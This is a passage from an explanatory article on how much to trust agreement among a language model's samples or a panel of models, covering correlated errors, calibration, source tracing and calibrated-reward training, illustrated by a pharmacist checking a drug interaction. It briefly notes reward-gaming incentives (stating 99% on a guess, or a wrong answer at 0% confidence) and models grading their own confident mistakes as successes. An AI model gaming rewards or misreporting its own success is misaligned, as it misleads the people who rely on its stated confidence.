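One possible remedy is to give more weight to samples in which the model is more confident. The same study compared seven ways of doing this with plain voting on the five collections of problems. It tested eight models, counting each of the two Qwen3 models once per mode and adding four from the Olmo 3 and Gemma 3 families. After a correction for the number of tests, none of the 280 combinations of method, model and collection was significantly better than plain voting. Without the correction, five passed the usual threshold, fewer than the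 fourteen or so expected by chance. Weighted and plain voting chose the same answer 98.5% of the time. Where they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of cases.

Bahuguna's measurements suggest why confidence may not help. In each sample from Qwen2.5-7B, he compared the probability of the chosen option letter with that of the next most probable letter. Even when a sample's answer differed from the most common one, the chosen letter was typically at least 780 million times as probable as the next. This fits the earlier finding that, by the end of a chain, the answer's probability mostly reflects what the chain has already concluded.

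Across all questions, the odds exceeded about 22,000 to one in 82% of right samples and 76% of wrong ones, so they carried some information. But the difference disappeared when Bahuguna compared right and wrong samples for the same question. Such a signal can help tell easy questions from hard ones. To improve a vote, it would have to show which of several conflicting answers to one question is right.

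Other measures of confidence may do better. In 2025, Taubenfeld and colleagues proposed weighting votes by the model's own assessment of each chain. Zhang and colleagues, in their finance study, describe this method as matching or beating plain voting with fewer samples. The 280 comparisons all used eight samples and did not include methods that discard low-confidence samples.

### Why a good ranking can go with bad calibration

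Agreement among chains is often a better guide than the alternatives to whether a model has answered a question correctly. On 50 GPQA questions, Ding found that agreement had a correlation of 0.31 with correctness for GPT-4.1 mini, compared with 0.21 for the model's stated confidence and 0.19 for the probability it gave to "true" when asked whether its answer was correct. These differences are well within the range of chance for so few questions.

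The study of the Qwen3, Olmo 3 and Gemma 3 models offers stronger evidence. It measured *entropy* in two ways. Entropy is low when probability is concentrated on few options. Entropy over the eight sampled answers, which measures how much they agree, ranked right answers above wrong ones 83% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. Entropy over the answer's tokens was erratic, and for a single model the same percentage ranged from 39% on one collection to 80% on another.

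Multiple-choice questions limit how well any such signal can rank, because some right answers are lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *K* of questions and otherwise guesses among four options, for a total accuracy of *A*. At best, a signal puts every known answer above every wrong one, but it can place lucky guesses above wrong ones only half of the time. Its highest possible score is therefore

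*K*/*A* + ½ × (1 − *K*)/(4*A*)

Gemma 3 12B was right on 38.6% of GPQA questions, which implies that it answered 18.1% without guessing. This limits agreement's score to about 73%. Agreement scored 60.5%, which looks less poor against that limit than against 100%.

A ranking depends only on the order of the scores, whereas calibration depends on their values. For example, a model might answer 100 questions, with all its samples agreeing on 50 of them and 80% agreeing on each of the other 50. If 30 of the unanimous answers and 10 of the others are right, the unanimous answers are three times as likely to be right and deserve more trust. Agreement then ranks a right answer above a wrong one 71% of the time, counting ties as half. But anyone who read agreement as the probability of being right would be overconfident, expecting 100% and 80% accuracy when the true rates are 60% and 20%. The expected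 calibration error is 0.5.

Drawing more samples does not by itself make agreement match the probability of being right. Estimating that probability from agreement requires questions with known answers, as with the calibration curves described earlier. The pharmacist would need to know how often the model had been right about other drug pairs when eight of its ten attempts agreed.

Such a correction may not carry over to another model. In the Qwen3 study, a program learned from one family of models how to combine agreement with five other signals, and then scored answers from another family. It usually still ranked the answers well, with ranking scores mostly between 81% and 86%. But a version fitted to Google's Gemma 3 had a calibration error of 0.343 on the Olmo 3 models, compared with 0.097 for a version fitted to Olmo 3.

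Agreement among answers can save computation even if it isn't a calibrated measure of confidence. A program that stops sampling early only has to predict which answer the full vote would choose, and early agreement is good evidence of that. Ding simulated a program that stopped once enough answers agreed, and it needed an average of 20 samples instead of 50, with no increase in errors. Bahuguna's version took eight samples and continued to 64 only if fewer than six agreed. With Qwen2.5-7B, it averaged 40 samples and was right 36.8% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the full vote.

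## Ways to give steps and votes their proper weight

A model that is wrong about a drug will often still be wrong on the fiftieth attempt, so a pharmacist may do better to ask different models and take a vote. Companies train their models separately, so if only one model makes an error, the others should outvote it. This method also doesn't require questions with known answers. However, models from different companies share many of their errors, which limits how much the vote helps.

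### Panels of different models

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and their most common label counted as correct. Across the pairs of models, the average correlation of errors was 0.39, so the effective number was

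9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

Kohli also simulated nine models with the same error rates as those in the real panel. The simulated models answered items of similar difficulty, but their errors were otherwise independent. The table compares the real panel with this simulation on three sets of language questions and a test of choosing the better of two responses.

| Task | Majority of nine | Best single model | Majority if independent |
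|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better response | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The 22-point gap in the first row partly reflects which pairs were used. On 821 of the 1,000 pairs, more than a fifth of the people disagreed with the label that counted as correct, and models that share a defensible minority reading are all marked wrong. But the nine models were still worth only 2.7 independent models on the clearest pairs, and 2.0 on the test of choosing responses.

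Agreement within the panel was still evidence that an answer was right. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs in the first set and were right on 90.9% of them, so unanimity had a likelihood ratio of about 3.9. High agreement among samples from one model had ratios below 2 in the experiments described earlier, although those experiments used other tasks and a looser definition of agreement.

Choosing models from different companies made little difference. The average correlation was 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different ones. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025), covers more than 350 models. As Kohli summarizes it, models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*,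 Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025) found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

Models can also agree for reasons other than shared knowledge. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) gave models random 32-character strings and made them choose A, B, C or D. There was no right answer, but some models' choices matched more often than chance would explain, with a correlation of up to 0.35. Such a shared preference could lead several models to the same guess on a question none of them can answer.

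When models share a bias, their votes can lose almost all independence. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, collected daily stock recommendations from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. In calm markets, when all three models gave a recommendation on the same stock, all three recommendations were Buy 97% of the time. Models that nearly always recommend buying are wrong together whenever a price falls, and these three were equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. The study covers 24 stocks over nine months, so the figure may not hold elsewhere.

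### When a panel is still useful

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues conclude from this that the group "knows" the answer but voting fails to recover it. The figure is weak evidence of knowledge, because fifteen models guessing at random among four options would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time.

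Finding the best model requires grading the models on questions with known answers. The vote did better than 11 of the 15 models, whose average accuracy was 75%, so a panel is a reasonable protection against picking a poor model when no such grades are available. When they are, the best model is usually the better choice. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) similarly found that, on seven sets of graded material, no panel that took the median of its judges' scores was clearly better than its best member.

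*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports a much better result for panels. On four sets of reasoning problems, the answer several models agreed on was right more often than the answer chosen by any of four trained verifiers, which are models that score proposed solutions. On the set with the lowest scores, consensus was right 35.9% of the time, compared with 26.8% to 32.3% for three of the verifiers and slightly less than 35.9% for the fourth. Accuracy rose as the panel grew.

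This is compatible with Kohli's findings, since a panel can beat trained verifiers without beating its own best member. The type of question probably matters too, because wrong answers to many reasoning problems can scatter over a wide range of values, whereas Kohli's models had only two or three options. A panel answering the pharmacist's yes-or-no question would lack that advantage, since all its wrong votes would go to the same answer.

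More sophisticated ways of combining votes have helped only a little. In Kohli's first set, giving more accurate models more weight raised the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 72.2%, which closed less than 1% of the gap to the accuracy predicted if the models' errors were independent. The best stable method on any of the four tasks closed 11% of the gap. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, so no method of choosing among their answers could have got those pairs right. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) reports more encouraging results, with a method that accounts for the dependence between judges and does better than the classical methods on three data sets.

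Another proposal is to have each model predict how the others will answer, then favor the answer that is more popular than predicted. With people, this can reveal an informed minority that expects the majority to be wrong. In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu tested this method with four models on 871 code-review items. Every version was about one percentage point less accurate than a plain majority vote.

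### Comparing reasons instead of counting answers

A vote discards the reasoning chains, even though they can show why the models disagree. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) merge the chains into a tree. Steps that mean the same thing become one branch, however many chains contain them, and the tree splits where the chains diverge. Another model then compares the next few steps on each side of the split.

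If eight of the pharmacist's chains assume that a drug does not affect an enzyme and two say that it blocks the enzyme, the tree shows a single disagreement, so the eight repetitions need not count as eight reasons. With models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, this method was about 3 percentage points more accurate than majority voting. It cannot help when all the chains make the same false assumption, because then the tree has no split at that point.

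*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) examines debates among three models from different companies. The models split two to one on 686 of 1,754 questions, and the minority was right in 25.5% of those cases, so reversing every such vote would do much more harm than good. A small classifier trained on features of the debate, such as whether the minority kept introducing new arguments, was right in 81% of the reversals it recommended. Having a language model read the same debates and decide which votes to reverse gave worse results than leaving every vote alone.

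The 81% figure may be somewhat inflated, because He and colleagues tuned the threshold for a reversal separately on each data set. The classifier also must be trained on past debates with known outcomes. Anyone who has such a record can use it more directly.

### Measuring how often similar answers were right

The pharmacist can measure how often a given vote is right without working out how strongly the ten attempts depend on one another. Suppose she puts 300 drug pairs with known answers to the same model, ten times each. For 60 of them, exactly eight of the ten answers are "safe", and 45 of those 60 pairs are safe. An eight-to-two vote on a new pair then justifies a probability of about 75% that it is safe, instead of the 98% that ten independent attempts would give. The measured frequency already accounts for the dependence, because the attempts on the old pairs depended on one another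 in the same way as the attempts on the new pair do.

With only 60 cases, chance alone leaves a range of about 64% to 86%. The correction also leaves the answers unchanged. The pharmacist can use it to judge how far to trust an eight-to-two vote, and in this case the vote is not reliable enough to use in advising a patient.

One can recalibrate stated confidence in the same way. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces XConf, which records a model's past tasks, the confidence it stated and whether it succeeded. For a new task, XConf finds the 50 past cases most similar in content and stated confidence, and calculates the share in which the model succeeded. It also shows the model these cases, has it restate its confidence, and averages the new figure with the success rate.

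On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions from many fields, the expected calibration errors were:

| Model | Stated confidence | Agreement of ten samples | XConf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.314 | 0.211 | 0.085 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.222 | 0.223 | 0.060 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.059 | 0.241 | 0.026 |

Unlike the other two measures, XConf had the benefit of graded cases. It generates one full answer instead of ten and can also be applied to computer programs and long tasks, where two samples rarely match exactly.

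XConf needs grades from outside the model. When the model graded its own past answers, XConf did worse than with no grades at all, because the model marked its confident mistakes as successes. Grades from a separate model, which were right 91% of the time, preserved most of the benefit. XConf was also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones when its records came from another model or another kind of task.

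A change in the type of question can be easy to miss when it alters the share of errors that inconsistency reveals but barely changes the error rate. Zhang and colleagues tested whether answers to finance questions stayed consistent under rewording. On an introductory exam for financial analysts, about 8% of answers were wrong, and roughly half of those were also inconsistent. On numerical questions about company reports, about 9% were wrong, but only a sixth of those were inconsistent. A correction fitted to one type of question could therefore mislead on the other, and Zhang and colleagues recommend grading a small sample in every new field.

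The pharmacist faces this problem with a newly approved drug. A record built from well-known drug pairs is weak evidence about pairs that the model's training text barely covered.

### Tracing reports to their origins

When the support comes from documents, researchers can check for overcounting directly by tracing where each document got its information. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, a Tencent search assistant, that had all passed a correctness check. Of these, 85 (about a third) cited several pages that did not have separate origins.

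A program that has a record of what each claim came from can use a simple rule to decide which claims count as independent. In *Stored Is Not Supported*, He and Yu (2026) trace every claim back to its original sources and count two claims as independent only if they have no source in common. Two summaries of the same leaflet do not count as independent, however different their wording. He and Yu checked that their program followed its rules on 24 hand-written cases, but did not test it with a language model or a search engine.

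The rule can also be too strict. Two medical reviews that each cover ten trials and share one would not count as independent, though most of their evidence is separate. Keeping only one review would waste evidence, as the instruction to count each source once did in the artificial world. Combining the evidence by trial, as Krishna and colleagues told models to do, avoids this.

Suppose the pharmacist has five favorable pages, and evidence from each separate origin has a likelihood ratio of 2. Starting from even odds, five separate origins would give a probability of 97%. If three of the pages only repeat one leaflet, there are three origins and the probability is 89%. If one of the other two pages also relied on the leaflet without mentioning it, the correct probability is 80%.

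That last dependence is hard to find, because rewording removes the matching sentences that software detects, and many pages don't say where their information came from. Shared mistakes are a better clue than shared facts. Two careful writers will both give the correct dose, but they are unlikely to give the same wrong trial date independently. This clue is weaker when language models wrote the pages, because two models can make the same mistake without either having seen the other's text.

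Zhao and colleagues also trained a small model to judge how well answers used their sources, then used its scores to train another model to write better answers. After this training, far fewer answers to 512 test questions lacked a proper citation. The number that failed because their sources were not independent rose from 123 to 172 because more answers reached that check, but the share of them that failed it fell from 43% to 35%. Some of these failures were unavoidable, since the model could not search for new documents and some questions came with only one original source.

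### Training a model to state the right probability

Developers often train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Confidence does not affect this reward, so a model loses nothing by stating 99% for a guess. Mehul Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a probability *q* with its answer, and use the reward

*c* − (*q* − *c*)²

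where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The subtracted term is the Brier score for that answer. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average reward works out to

*p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The first part is largest for the answer most likely to be right, and the second is zero only when the stated confidence *q* equals *p*, the probability that the answer is right. At *p* = 0.6, the average reward is 0.36 for a stated confidence of 60% and 0.24 for 95%. Both parts of the reward are necessary, because with the Brier score alone, a model could avoid any penalty by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating 0% confidence.

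Damani and colleagues report that training with the ordinary reward made calibration worse. Training with their reward improved calibration without lowering accuracy, both on the kinds of question used in training and on other kinds.

This reward discourages overcounting, whatever causes it. If re-checking raises a model's stated confidence from 60% to 95% while its accuracy stays at 60%, the model gets less reward. A model also gets more reward if it can tell independent reports from copies, which a single calibration curve cannot do. But the incentive is small. In the earlier example, the correct probability was 0.93 for the claim backed by three independent reports and 0.70 for the claim backed by three copies of one report. A model that stated 0.81 for both would lose only about 0.013 per answer. Training would therefore probably need many examples in which the number of separate sources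 varies and the text gives some clue to that number.

The method requires gradable questions and access to the model's weights. Zhang and colleagues, who built XConf, add that a trained estimate stays fixed until the model is retrained, while a stored record can grow with every graded task.

### Checks that can fail when the model is wrong

The corrections described so far mostly adjust confidence in the answers a model has already given. An outside check, such as running a program, measuring a quantity or reading a new trial report, can also give us reason to reject a popular answer and accept a rare one. Like a re-check, it is useful only if a wrong answer could fail it.

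Suppose a model solves a problem correctly in 10% of its attempts and gives one particular wrong solution in 40%. A large vote would choose the wrong solution. Now add a test that every right solution passes and that only one in twenty of the wrong attempts passes. A solution that passes is right with probability

0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.69

But if the test has a gap that lets through the popular wrong solution and no other wrong one, the figure is 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.40) = 0.20. This can easily happen when the same model writes both the solution and the test, because one misunderstanding of the problem can affect both.

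When answers can't be checked, drawing more samples may only repeat a shared error. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues pooled 25 answers from each of five open models to yes-or-no questions on general knowledge, common sense, expert subjects and future events. None of five ways of combining the answers was consistently more accurate than a single answer. Self-consistency can help in mathematics without a checker when wrong answers differ from one another, so the researchers go too far in attributing the success of voting there to the availability of checkers.

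Checking every answer takes a lot of work, so one has to choose which to check. *LLMs as a Jury* suggests asking two models first and consulting the full panel of four only if they disagree. This saves computation but doesn't catch errors the two models share. *JuryProbe* (2026) treats some agreement as a warning sign. If a panel accepts a factual claim when its members are likely to miss the same falsehood, the program checks the claim against outside evidence. The second approach is safer for the pharmacist because a unanimous wrong "yes" is the most dangerous result.

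Formal proof is the clearest case in which a very long chain can be trusted. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows, by fixed rules, from definitions, axioms and results already proved. An accepted proof can therefore be trusted regardless of its length, the model's confidence or the number of earlier failed attempts.

*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, by Nat Sothanaphan (2026), describes such a proof, which settles a question the mathematician Paul Erdős asked about when one product of factorials divides another. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's Aristotle produced the proof in Lean, and Sothanaphan translated it into ordinary mathematics. A reader can rely on the checker to know whether the theorem is true, without judging each step.

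The checker cannot establish whether the formal statement means what people intended. A person still has to judge that, but only needs to read a few lines instead of the whole proof. The checker also cannot test a premise about the world. If the pharmacist's model assumed that a drug does not affect an enzyme, a formal proof could show that the conclusion follows from this assumption, but the drugs might still be dangerous together. A study that measured the level of one drug in patients' blood, with and without the other, could show that the assumption is false.

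### A procedure for readers

Someone who has to act on a long chain or a near-unanimous vote can go through these steps:

1. Find the few claims that would change the answer if they were false. Give no extra weight to restatements, or to re-checks that would have passed anyway.
2. Ask what the matching answers have in common. Treat ten runs of one model as one source, and a panel of different models as perhaps two or three.
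3. Follow cited documents back to their origins, and combine everything that comes from the same study or report before counting it.
4. Look for a record of how often similar answers, with similar agreement, were right. If there is none, do not read eight votes out of ten as 80%.
5. Test the most doubtful of the important claims with something that could contradict it, such as a calculation by separate software, a measurement, or a document with a different origin.
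6. If no such test is possible and a mistake would be serious, do not act on the answer alone. The pharmacist should consult an interaction database or a specialist before telling the patient that the drugs are safe together.
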